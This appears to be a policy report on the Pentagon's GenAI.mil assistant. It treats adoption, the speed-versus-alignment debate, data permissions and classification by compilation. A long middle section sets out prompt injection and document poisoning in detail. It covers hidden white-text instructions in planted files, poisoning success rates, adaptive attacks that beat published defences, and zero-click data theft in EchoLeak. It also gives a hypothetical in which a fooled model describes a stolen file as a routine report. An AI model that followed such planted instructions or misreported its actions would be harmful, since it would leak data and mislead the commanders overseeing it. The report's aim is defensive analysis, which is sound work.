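In Glassman's own account, the hours his short-handed team saved on its report made up for those of missing colleagues. An hour spent covering for someone who resigned is not available for training. The tool may have prevented a worse outcome, but the team had no more time for its mission than before the cuts. Glassman also said that mechanics may have less use for GenAI.mil because they don't spend the day typing, so extra hours for turning wrenches are an odd example of its benefits.

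Some of the time these tools save may go into more paperwork. When a draft takes minutes, an office can write longer documents and send more of them, which gives everyone who receives them more to read. A unit could test whether the tools free up time for other work by comparing its training days or completed repairs before and after adopting them, allowing for changes in staffing.

### The race with rivals

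Hegseth calls military AI a race and concludes that "speed wins". In his strategy, he tells the CDAO to get new models to staff within 30 days of public release. Hudgins says that Gemini 3.5 Flash reached GenAI.mil on the day of its public release, so the target is achievable. Annett and Giordano write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael believes the department has historically deployed too little AI. In May 2026 he told senators that without a dominant technological advantage, American service members "will pay the price in combat".

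At the same hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin, the subcommittee's ranking member, estimated that China was about six to 12 months behind the United States (transcript, Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The argument predates this administration's platform. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Pentagon opposed a proposed pause on generative AI, arguing that adversaries could get ahead.

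These statements combine two races, one to develop the most capable models and another to get staff to use them. Slotkin's estimate seems to be about the first. China's lag in developing models is weak evidence of how many Chinese officers draft reports with a chatbot. A country could slow the training of new models without taking tools away from its staff, and an office that waits a month for its staff to be trained is not disarming.

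The better argument for speed is that a headquarters that uses agents for routine documents now can learn where they fail before it trusts them with more serious work. It might also discover uses that no planner would have thought of. Hegseth makes a version of this argument when he calls for "learning speed" and quick feedback from operators. But staff learn from failures only if they notice and record them, so the same argument also supports publishing error rates internally.

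### "Risk in everything"

In what is probably the strategy's most contested sentence, Hegseth asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. He gives no estimate of either risk, and the balance must vary by task. With a travel form, a mistake does little harm, but so does another month of filling it in by hand. In network defence, delay and error can both be disastrous. If one rule covers all these tasks, officials don't have to compare the risks for each.

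Michael's argument is more modest. DefenseScoop summarised his answer to a concern about mistakes as "There's 'risk in everything'", and he pointed to written policies and guardrails. He was talking about the average employee, not forces in combat. He compared AI to a web browser, which staff can also misuse and which the department also controls through rules. The comparison works for forbidden uses but is less helpful for honest mistakes, because a model, unlike a browser, writes new text that an employee may send under their own name.

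He also said that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was a waiting list. That is good evidence of interest, but it is one sign-up for every 30 users he claimed at the time. Constantin makes a stronger case for the official view, arguing that job descriptions and draft reports carry relatively low risk because a human reviewer can catch a wrong statistic. In practice, reviewers may not always catch such errors.

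Poor data can limit the benefits even when staff follow every rule. Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that none of the department's AI capabilities would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order".

### Users, refusal and unapproved tools

Staff disagreed about the platform from the start. An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that he had used it to write standard operating procedures for his company, and that it had covered points he hadn't considered. He had given it an outline and exact instructions, and he warned others to check the facts. A reservist who used it for 60-day training plans found them fine, but they lacked doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop" (generic, low-quality text). A senior Army official thought the model might be the best the Army had received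 so far. Another defence official said people were "furious" that the platform offered less than NIPRGPT.

A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use it until somebody told him which workflows it was for. Others worried that troops would stop learning to write for themselves. These views come from a handful of mostly anonymous interviews in the first fortnight, so they are better evidence about the launch than about how staff feel now. Reluctance is also common elsewhere. Rogelberg cites an April 2026 survey by WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP, in which more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand, and only 9% trusted AI with complex tasks.

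Withholding these tools also carries risks. Some of the troops DefenseScoop interviewed had already used public chatbots for administrative work, and one official feared that sensitive data had spilled into commercial models. Michael said that staff were using AI in their private lives before the Pentagon offered it at work. If the department withdrew GenAI.mil, some of them would probably go back to public tools, where the Pentagon doesn't control storage or access. An IL5 platform is clearly a better place than a public tool for a personnel record or a contractor's bid.

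That is a good reason to offer an approved tool and make it pleasant enough to use, but not to tell every employee to use it every day. The enlisted leader who writes his own memos leaks nothing to a public chatbot. Glassman described the department's leaders as "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. Someone who uses the tool because the boss is counting log-ins has less reason to choose tasks where it helps or to report when it doesn't.

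## Hidden instructions and planted documents

An adversary can mislead a model on purpose by writing a document for it to find, much as an outdated regulation misleads it by accident. The document may contain false information, or instructions that the model carries out as if its own user had typed them.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

A model processes everything in its context window as one sequence of tokens, whether the text came from the operator, the sergeant or a retrieved regulation. *Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models and AI Agent Systems* (Gulyamov, Gulyamov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Software can put markers around each part, and developers train models to give the user's request priority over a retrieved passage. But the markers are tokens too, and training only changes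 how likely the model is to follow a given sentence.

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types part of a database command into an ordinary form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because the command and the contents are both ordinary sentences. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) concludes that checking the format of the input cannot reliably stop the attack.

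Developers also cannot train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document. The agent with the overdue trucks was useful because it read a special rule for vehicles used in sand and acted on it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) calls such jobs context-dependent tasks and notes that attackers can exploit them. The model has to follow the legitimate instructions in the documents it reads and ignore the planted ones.

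### Injection and poisoning

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *SEAL* (2026) calls it direct if the attacker controls the user's request, and indirect if the attacker hides the instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, a stored memory or the description of a tool. Knowledge-base poisoning means planting false or manipulative documents in the collection a system retrieves from.

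| Attack | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Someone with a stolen account types a request designed to get around the system's rules | What the system does |
| Indirect injection | A contractor's parts bulletin contains a hidden sentence addressed to AI systems | What the system does for an unsuspecting user |
| Knowledge-base poisoning | A forged amendment gives the brake-inspection interval as 90 days | What the system reports as fact |

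Planting a document that contains instructions is both poisoning and indirect injection. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tests this case, where the search tool works properly but the database it searches contains malicious documents.

A sentence addressed to an AI system looks out of place in a maintenance manual, whereas a false service interval of "every 90 days" looks like any other. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms, and gives this as one reason an attacker might prefer false content. False content can still lead to harmful actions, since an agent that reads "every 90 days" will leave overdue trucks on the road while following its instructions.

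### One hostile file

Suppose an intelligence section keeps captured files, contractors' documents and open-source reports in one searchable collection. An analyst asks for a summary of enemy activity near a river crossing. The enemy expected some of its laptops to be captured and planted a file on one of them with a hidden instruction to leave bridging equipment out of any summary. Defense News reports that attackers sometimes hide such text by making it white or tiny. Software that extracts the text still picks up the instruction, even though a person looking at the page misses it.

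The attack succeeds only if the file enters the collection, the search retrieves it, the model follows the instruction, and no person or program stops the result. With invented probabilities for each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of success is

0.80 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.02, or 2%

Halving any one of the four halves the total, so a defence can help without being perfect.

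If the system only writes summaries, the commander may read that the enemy has no means of crossing. If it is an agent that can send messages or change records, a different hidden instruction could make it email the section's reports to someone or delete them. Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli cyberwarfare unit who now runs a security company, told Defense News that such an attack is "like having a spy in your ranks". The officers in that article were warning of a likely attack, not describing one that had happened.

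*The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, is the closest published test of an altered summary. A simulated attacker put an instruction into a network log that a model then summarised for a security analyst. The instruction was meant to make the summary include the attacker's email address. Army Cyber Command's operators also query network data in ordinary language, and any intruder on a network creates some of its data through their own activity.

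The attack worked in 16.1% of 2,250 runs, but the rate varied widely with the number of log entries. With ten entries, one of them hostile, it worked in 60.4% of runs. With 50 entries, it never worked, even though the search retrieved the hostile entry every time. With 100 entries, it also never worked, but the search never retrieved the hostile entry, so those runs did not test the model's resistance.

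Those tests used five small open models, and the project's report is not peer reviewed, so the percentages may not apply to the models the Pentagon uses. The higher success rate of attacks in small batches is more worrying, because an analyst investigating an incident will often narrow the search to a few suspicious entries. An attacker can imitate such entries, and in runs with ten entries, a hostile entry written to look like a security alert succeeded 55.6% of the time.

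### Stealing data without a click

Some attackers want to steal data from the system. Gulyamov and colleagues use the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. If the system lacks even one of these three features, an outsider cannot use it to steal data in this way.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads an employee's email and files, had all three. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in it, which they named EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send the employee one email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the software retrieved that email along with internal documents, and the model followed the instructions and put confidential data inside a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer contacted that address automatically,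 which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

Microsoft had installed a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links and a list of permitted web domains. The researchers got past all three. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here refers to the product. Microsoft reported no known attack on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

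*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, five months after its discovery. The attack also began with an email, but the victim had to click a link. In 2025 researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which worked when a user had connected the feature to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers instead of the victim's computer, so the victim's organisation might have found no trace of the theft in its own logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August, about two months after receiving the report.

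An isolated network, with no connection to the internet, removes the easiest way for data to get out. The private data remains, and is usually more sensitive than on a connected network. Untrusted content still arrives because staff bring in captured files, contractors' documents and news reports through approved transfers. An agent could also leak data by sending a file to someone on the same network who has no right to read it, or by copying a secret sentence into a report that staff later release to an ally. Isolation doesn't protect the river-crossing summary either, since the attacker wants to mislead the commander and doesn't need to receive anything.

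Isolating a system makes it harder for an attacker to learn from failure. Someone who plants a file on a captured laptop may never find out whether a model read it. But if the system uses a commercial model, the attacker can test the attack on the public version first.

The unclassified GenAI.mil platform holds sensitive information and can draw on public web pages, so it has at least two of the three ingredients. Whether it has the third depends on which outside addresses and mailboxes its tools can reach.

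### What the poisoning experiments measured

Researchers have been testing planted documents since at least 2024. Zou and colleagues chose questions and wrong answers in advance, then wrote five texts for each question that the search would retrieve and that would lead the model to give the wrong answer. They added these texts to a collection of about 2.68 million genuine ones. The model gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the target questions, even though the simulated attacker could not see the collection or query the search software or the model.

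The size of the collection gave little protection because the planted texts had to compete only with genuine passages on the same question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only if the retrieved passages include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. A rule repeated in many documents should therefore be harder to falsify than a torque value that appears in one manual.

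Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked agents for driving, question answering and health records. They planted false examples in each agent's memory or document collection, designed to surface only when a request contained a particular phrase. The planted examples made up less than 0.1% of the entries. The search retrieved them for 82% of requests containing the phrase, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. Performance on requests without the phrase fell by less than 1%, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the attack. But the attacker needs users to include the phrase, which would be easier for someone who writes an office's shared prompt templates.

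An agent can also store hostile text in its own memory. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the agent's software saves material to memory after each session and retrieves some of it before the next. If the agent reads a planted passage once, the passage can return in later sessions, even after someone deletes the original document.

Later attacks use more natural language, which makes them harder for filters to spot. Qian (2026) wrote fluent planted texts that made up 0.016% of a collection, and the search retrieved them 74.2% of the time. Combining several defences reduced the attack's success considerably but slowed the system.

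Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) ran the most directly military experiment, described in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*. They attacked their own system for directing drones, ground vehicles and a robot that guard a set of gates. The system runs a model on local equipment, retrieves relevant operating rules for each command and has a second model check the result. They had set out this design in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026). The rule base held 60 genuine rules, covering workflow, rules of engagement and what each machine could do, and the software retrieved three of its rules for each command.

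Solanki and colleagues added one hostile rule that used words common to many kinds of command. The software retrieved it for 17 of 20 test commands (85%). If the software had picked its three rules at random from the 61, it would have retrieved the hostile one about 5% of the time. With five hostile rules added, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were hostile, which left almost no room for genuine ones.

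The 85% figure is how often the planted rule reached the model. Solanki and colleagues counted every such mission as a failure but did not measure how often the model followed the rule, and the log-summary test shows that the two rates can differ widely. The experiment also ran only in simulation, and it assumed that the attacker could write to the rule base and knew which embedding model the system used. Anyone with that much access to a real unit's rules of engagement would already be a serious problem. Still, one general-purpose rule was enough, so the attacker did not have to know what commanders would ask.

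### Fifty attempts

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt at the attack on the intelligence section has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The enemy could make those attempts by planting 50 different files.

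The best data on success rates comes from a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios involving office tools, programming and computer use. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the model take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack.

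| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (the contest's lowest rate) | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% (the example above) | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 8.5% (the contest's highest rate) | 59% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

In the contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants as a group neither ran out of ideas nor became much better. That supports using a constant success rate for large numbers of attempts, but it doesn't show that attempts on any one system are independent. Suppose an attack is impossible in half of all systems and works 4% of the time in the rest. The average rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts on a randomly chosen system is 44%, compared with 64% if every system had a 2% rate.

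Repetition also helps the defender. If staff have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, they have a 92% chance of noticing at least one out of 50 attempts. This helps only if someone then searches the collection for the other attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. A foreign intelligence service would have to work out both. The models tested are also no longer the newest, though the organisers ran further rounds up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). An office choosing a model should ask for its results in the latest round, because models differed widely and more capable ones were only slightly more resistant.

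### Making the model harder to fool

Filters scan incoming text for hostile instructions or outgoing text for signs of data theft. They are inexpensive to run and catch crude attacks, but EchoLeak got past several in a row. A filter strict enough to stop every suspicious command could also remove much of what an intelligence analyst needs, because captured orders and Army manuals consist largely of instructions.

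A simpler approach is to tell the model what to trust, either by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested both in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. They tested 12 published defences in all, including some that rely on training, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The attackers in these tests had plenty of computing power and could keep trying, whereas someone planting a file on a captured laptop could not. Even so, a vendor's figure from a fixed set of old attacks is weak evidence of how a defence would perform against a determined adversary.

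Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. Such training probably accounts for part of the 17-fold difference between the best model in the contest, with a rate of 0.5%, and the worst, with 8.5%. As the table shows, even 0.5% isn't low enough for an agent that reads thousands of hostile documents. A more resistant model may also be less useful. The Emerging Evaluations Project warns that a model may ignore an attacker's instruction because it is bad at following instructions in general.

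Combining keyword search with vector search can help against some planted documents. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 documents and found the combination effective against texts tuned for vector search alone. An attacker who knows that both searches are used could write a text that also contains the right keywords.

Solanki and colleagues built a detector to find planted rules among their battlefield rules. A genuine rule tends to resemble others in its own category, such as rules of engagement, while their planted rules were about equally similar to all three categories. The detector caught all 24 planted rules without flagging a genuine one, and it added seven milliseconds per mission. But they set its cut-off after seeing the gap between the genuine and planted rules, so a perfect score on those same rules is to be expected. They acknowledge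 that an attacker might evade the detector by writing rules that fit a single category. The system also deletes any flagged rule permanently without asking an operator, so a false alarm could remove a genuine limit on the use of force.

A record of each document's source offers better protection for a collection like this. For each rule, the system can store the names of its supplier and approver and a digital signature that reveals any change. Ordinary software can then reject anything not on the approved list, however convincing its wording. Someone has to approve each rule and protect the list, which is manageable for 60 rules but slow for a collection the size of the Pentagon's policy library.

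Captured files can't pass such a test because the enemy wrote them, but the section still wants to read them. For these files, a source record helps mainly after someone finds the hidden instruction, when the section can use it to trace every summary that drew on the file. A warning label in the context window may help less than expected, because models barely changed their answers when researchers gave them only the date of an outdated document.

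### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem". Caspi advises limiting its impact. Organisations can do this with least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises reports on a river crossing doesn't need to read personnel files or send email, and if its account can't do either, a hidden instruction can't make it do so. Defense News gives the example of Ask Sage, which lets Army users restrict the data that a model can reach. However, a narrowly restricted assistant is less convenient because it can't answer questions that involve several offices, and that ability is often what made it attractive.

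A stronger design separates reading from acting. One model reads the untrusted files but has no tools, while a second model controls the tools and never sees the files. For the river crossing, the first model could fill in a form with a place, a date and a number of vehicles. Ordinary software would check that the vehicle count is a number and pass the form to the second model, so a hidden instruction to send email would have no route to the model that can send it.

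The form can still contain a false number, so this design does not protect the summary from poisoning or from an instruction to leave out the bridging equipment. It also loses any information the form has no field for, such as an odd remark that an analyst would have noticed. If the reading model is allowed to pass on free text instead, that text can include the hidden instruction. The design therefore suits routine jobs better than open-ended research. It also costs more to run two models than one.

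The last defence is to have a person approve an action before it takes effect. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* notes that approvals add delay, and staff who are asked to approve every file an agent opens will soon stop reading the requests. It makes more sense to require approval for actions that send information out or that nobody can undo. The approval screen should show the actual tool call, including the recipient and the attachments. Ordinary software should produce the screen, because a model that has followed a hidden instruction may describe a stolen file as a routine status report.

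## Permissions, secrecy and what combined data reveals

Sensitive information can reach the wrong people even when nobody is attacking and the software works as designed.

| Problem | Example | Who can now see the information |
|---|---|---|
| Spillage: classified data on a lower network | A planner pastes a paragraph from a secret plan into the unclassified GenAI.mil | Users or administrators without a secret clearance |
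| Over-broad access within one network | A clerk asks about leave policy and gets a passage from a colleague's disciplinary file | An authorised user with no need for it |
| Exposure to a supplier | An official uploads a contract to a public chatbot | The company that runs the chatbot |

GenAI.mil's IL5 authorisation helps most with the supplier problem, because reviewers examine how the service stores and separates data. It can't stop the planner from pasting the paragraph, and it doesn't keep the clerk out, because the clerk is an authorised user.

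GenAI.mil is approved for CUI, but Olness's guide for technical staff lists personal and health information as strictly prohibited, along with classified data. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* sets the same rule for Marines. Personnel records are a typical kind of CUI, so the approval covers less than a user might think. It is hard to see, for example, how anyone could draft an award submission without naming the recipient. The Department of Homeland Security's DHSChat does accept personal information, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools*.

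### Filtering before the search

When retrieval software splits a document into passages, it should attach the document's access rules to each one. When someone asks a question, it should look up that person's roles and keep a passage only if

user's roles ∩ roles allowed to read the passage ≠ ∅

which means that the two lists share at least one role. The software then ranks what is left, and the model sees only passages the user could have opened. Real rules can be stricter, for example by requiring both a clearance and a current assignment.

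The software could instead pick the five best passages and then remove any the user is not allowed to read. If four of the five come from a restricted investigation file, the model has to answer from one passage, even if the collection holds dozens of others the user is allowed to read. Giving the model all five and telling it to keep the restricted ones secret would be much worse, because an instruction only makes disclosure less likely. The model may still paraphrase a passage that it would not quote.

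According to Olness, the AI on GenAI.mil inherits the user's permissions on the War Data Platform, so it cannot query a logistics or finance dataset that the user may not see. This is the right design, but he gives no test results, and military systems do not always enforce such limits. In October 2025 Reuters reported an Army memo about a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a battlefield data system from Anduril, Palantir and other companies. The memo warned that "we cannot control who sees what" and that any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance. The Army said it had since dealt with the problems. The prototype was not a chatbot, but an assistant that relied on its permissions would have had the same weakness.

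### Copies, shared agents and old conversations

If a logistics officer exports a table from the War Data Platform and uploads it to a chat workspace, the workspace's rules determine who can read the copy. In NIPRGPT, uploaded documents were private unless the user shared them, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). The Coast Guard's guide lists shared workspaces among the features of both CamoGPT and DHSChat. A colleague who could not open the original table may therefore be able to question an assistant about the copy. If nobody deletes the copy when the officer changes jobs, it can also outlast the officer's own access to the original.

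Whose permissions a shared agent uses determines what data its users can reach. Olness suggests building an agent that reads a contractor's technical proposal and checks the company's record on the War Data Platform. If the agent queries the platform through its builder's account, everyone who uses it gets the builder's access. Using each person's own account avoids this, though two people may then get different answers to the same question. A third option is to give the agent its own account with narrow access. The Vanguard USA reports that Army Cyber Command does something similar, giving its agents the limited permissions of a new human operator.

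None of these arrangements protects files the builder attached to the agent. The Marine Corps allows contractors with government equipment to use GenAI.mil, so a carelessly shared procurement agent could show one company's proposal to another company's employee. Olness's guide doesn't explain whose permissions apply when one person builds an agent and another uses it.

Saved conversations are another kind of copy, and a saved answer can repeat a restricted passage without that passage's access rules. Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* explains that a retained Copilot record includes the prompt, the response, the files consulted, the time and the user's identity. Deleting a chat may only hide it. In George Mason University's own assistant, a deleted chat disappears from the user's list but stays in the database, where some other accounts can read it.

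Agencies have good reasons to keep some of this material. The Air Force logged and audited NIPRGPT conversations partly to detect misuse. Saved prompts are likely to be federal records if staff circulate them or use them for official purposes, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. But agencies may destroy many short-lived records once they no longer need them, so they are not legally required to keep every chat indefinitely.

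### Which units will be unready in 60 days?

Permission filters don't help when a user is allowed to read every source but the combination is sensitive. Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules for classified national security information, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification and that no item reveals alone. This is classification by compilation, sometimes called the mosaic effect.

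MeriTalk reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data, all properly protected. Someone then asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems over the next 60 days.

Here is how that could work for three companies that each have 40 trucks and need 32 for their mission. The figures are invented.

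| Company | Trucks ready now (readiness data) | Trucks that need a new part within 60 days (maintenance data) | Parts arrive (supply data) | Company leaves (deployment data) | Trucks ready on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 10 | Day 20 | Day 60 | 36 |
| B | 35 | 9 | Day 85 | Day 60 | 26 |
| C | 33 | 6 | Day 90 | Not scheduled | 27 |

All three companies have enough trucks today. Company A's parts arrive in time for mechanics to fit them, but B's and C's do not. Company B will therefore be six trucks short on the day it leaves. An adversary with this table would know which company to watch and when, and might try to delay its parts further.

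An analyst with a spreadsheet could do the same subtraction, but would probably have to ask several offices for the data, and someone might ask what it was for. With an AI assistant, an officer can type one question and have the answer before anyone has considered whether it is sensitive. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports that an OpenAI official suggested a similar use for ChatGPT Mil, reconciling supply and maintenance information.

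Olness warns that AI can quickly turn unclassified data into a classified picture, and he tells users to take "extreme caution" when they combine datasets in a single prompt. That advice is too narrow, because an officer could ask four separate questions and put the answers in one document. Reviewing every combination in advance would also be impractical, since twenty datasets can form 4,845 different groups of four.

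### Who marks the answer?

An official with original classification authority can make the initial decision to classify information. Other staff classify derivatively, by applying an existing decision from a marked document or a security classification guide. According to an Air Force notice in SAM Daily (2008), an originally classified document has a "Classified By" line and a reason, while a derivatively classified one has a "Derived From" line.

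The officer with the 60-day list has no classified source to derive a marking from. If a classification guide classifies a unit's shortages combined with its departure date as secret, the officer must mark the list secret and cite the guide. If no guide covers the combination, the officer should protect the list as if it were classified and ask an original classification authority to decide. The model can suggest a marking but has no authority to decide.

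The classification level depends on how much damage to national security disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is confidential if the expected harm is "damage", secret if it is "serious damage", and top secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". An authority might decide that one company's six missing trucks need only CUI protection. A list of every Army unit that will be unready, with dates, would probably be at least secret.

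If the list is secret, the officer has caused a spillage just by asking a question on an unclassified network. Security staff would have to remove the answer from the chat history, the logs and any document the officer copied it into.

Current instructions give users little help in judging whether combined data is sensitive. The Department of the Interior (2026) makes staff responsible for judging sensitivity from document markings or by seeking guidance. That works for an uploaded file, but an answer the tool generates may have no markings. The Air Force's FAQ told NIPRGPT users to consider the "cumulative effect" of what they entered, but a supply clerk may not know which combinations are sensitive, especially since some classification guides are classified.

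### The classification pilot

The Pentagon has wanted software to help with classification for years. Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018) describes its search for a tool that could suggest a document's classification level, control who received it and redact parts of it automatically.

On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force. The Air Force secretary will run the pilot and the undersecretary for intelligence and security will oversee it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Feinberg wants a limited version in use within 180 days, by 3 April 2027. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* already described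 a rollout on 24 November 2026.

ACME is supposed to manage classification and declassification guidance from creation to retirement. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* reports that on 28 August the Air Force asked companies for information and gave them one week to reply. The case for automation is strong. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) cites an Air Force notice that attributes high error rates and frequent over-classification to the current manual process. The notice also mentions a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, which would take one person about 2,300 working years to read at two minutes a page.

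A related Air Force tool, Battering Ram, turns paper classification guides into structured data. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security official, says in AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process* that some guides allow the same information to be unclassified or top secret. He wants a database that lists the conditions for each level. It could help with the 60-day list if someone had entered a rule about shortages and departure dates. Without that rule, the software would have to predict the harm from a new combination, which is much harder.

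Feinberg wrote that, if the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. This could mean a searchable record of what officials decide, which would be useful and fairly safe, or it could mean that software makes some of the decisions. The published accounts don't make clear which he intends, and they don't mention marking chatbot answers. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which models the pilot would use.

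Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human errors, both in marking documents too high and in marking them too low. But he warned that it could also produce errors faster, and that adversaries could piece together secrets from separately declassified documents. An error rate of only 1% would mean 1.4 million misjudged pages in the backlog. The pilot should give the software and human reviewers the same documents and compare their errors. It should count secrets marked too low separately, because a released secret can't be taken back.

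### What suppliers promise

Google Cloud (2025) says that the department's data on GenAI.mil is "never used to train Google's public models". OpenAI says the data stays isolated in the government environment and does not train its "public or commercial models". These promises don't rule out training a separate military model. Neither announcement says how long the company keeps conversations or which of its employees can read them.

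The Pentagon has discussed this kind of training. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports a plan to train military versions of commercial models in secure data centres. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials intended to try unclassified data first. By September 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) was reporting early deployments of "military-tuned" models, though tuning a model need not involve classified data.

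Training a model on secret documents would bypass the permission filter. Retrieval software can show a passage to one user and withhold it from another, but a model's parameters have no access list, so a model trained on one command's intelligence reports might reveal their contents to users from another. Training a separate model for each group would prevent this, but it would cost more and leave less training data for each model.

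Government reviewers can inspect how a supplier stores data, but outsiders mostly cannot. The Air Force treated details of NIPRGPT's architecture, security mechanisms and incident response as controlled unclassified information (CUI). That makes the details harder to find, both for attackers and for anyone who wants to check claims about the system. There appears to be no public audit of how GenAI.mil enforces permissions or what data its suppliers retain.

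The better-documented government leaks involve public chatbots. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to ChatGPT the previous summer. The uploads set off automated warnings. The agency said he had permission for limited use. In Australia, a contractor for the New South Wales government uploaded personal details from a flood-recovery programme to ChatGPT in March 2025.

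Approving particular applications may not be enough to prevent such leaks. MeriTalk describes a hospitality company whose staff uploaded personnel records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI assistant. The company had approved WhatsApp but not the new feature.

### What protection costs

A permission filter can leave a user with an incomplete answer. An officer without access to the deployment data who asks about the next 60 days will see that companies B and C are both short of trucks, but not that B is about to leave. The assistant could warn that it had left out a source, but sometimes even the source's existence is secret. In The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, calls the general problem a Catch-22, because too much data creates security risks and too little makes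 the tool less useful.

Keeping sensitive datasets in separate collections gives stronger protection. If the unclassified assistant cannot query readiness and deployment data together, nobody will produce the 60-day list there by accident. But Olness hopes that joining datasets will let engineers find every programme affected by a changed standard. A reasonable compromise would be to have GenAI.mil block combinations already known to be dangerous and let cleared staff use them on the secret network. Fewer mechanics would probably see the results there, so mistakes in the maintenance records might go uncorrected for longer.

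Logs can show that someone has asked about shortages, parts and departure dates in separate chats, but only if someone reads them, and by then the system has already given the answers. The logs are also another store of sensitive text. Deleting them sooner reduces that risk but leaves investigators with less to work with.

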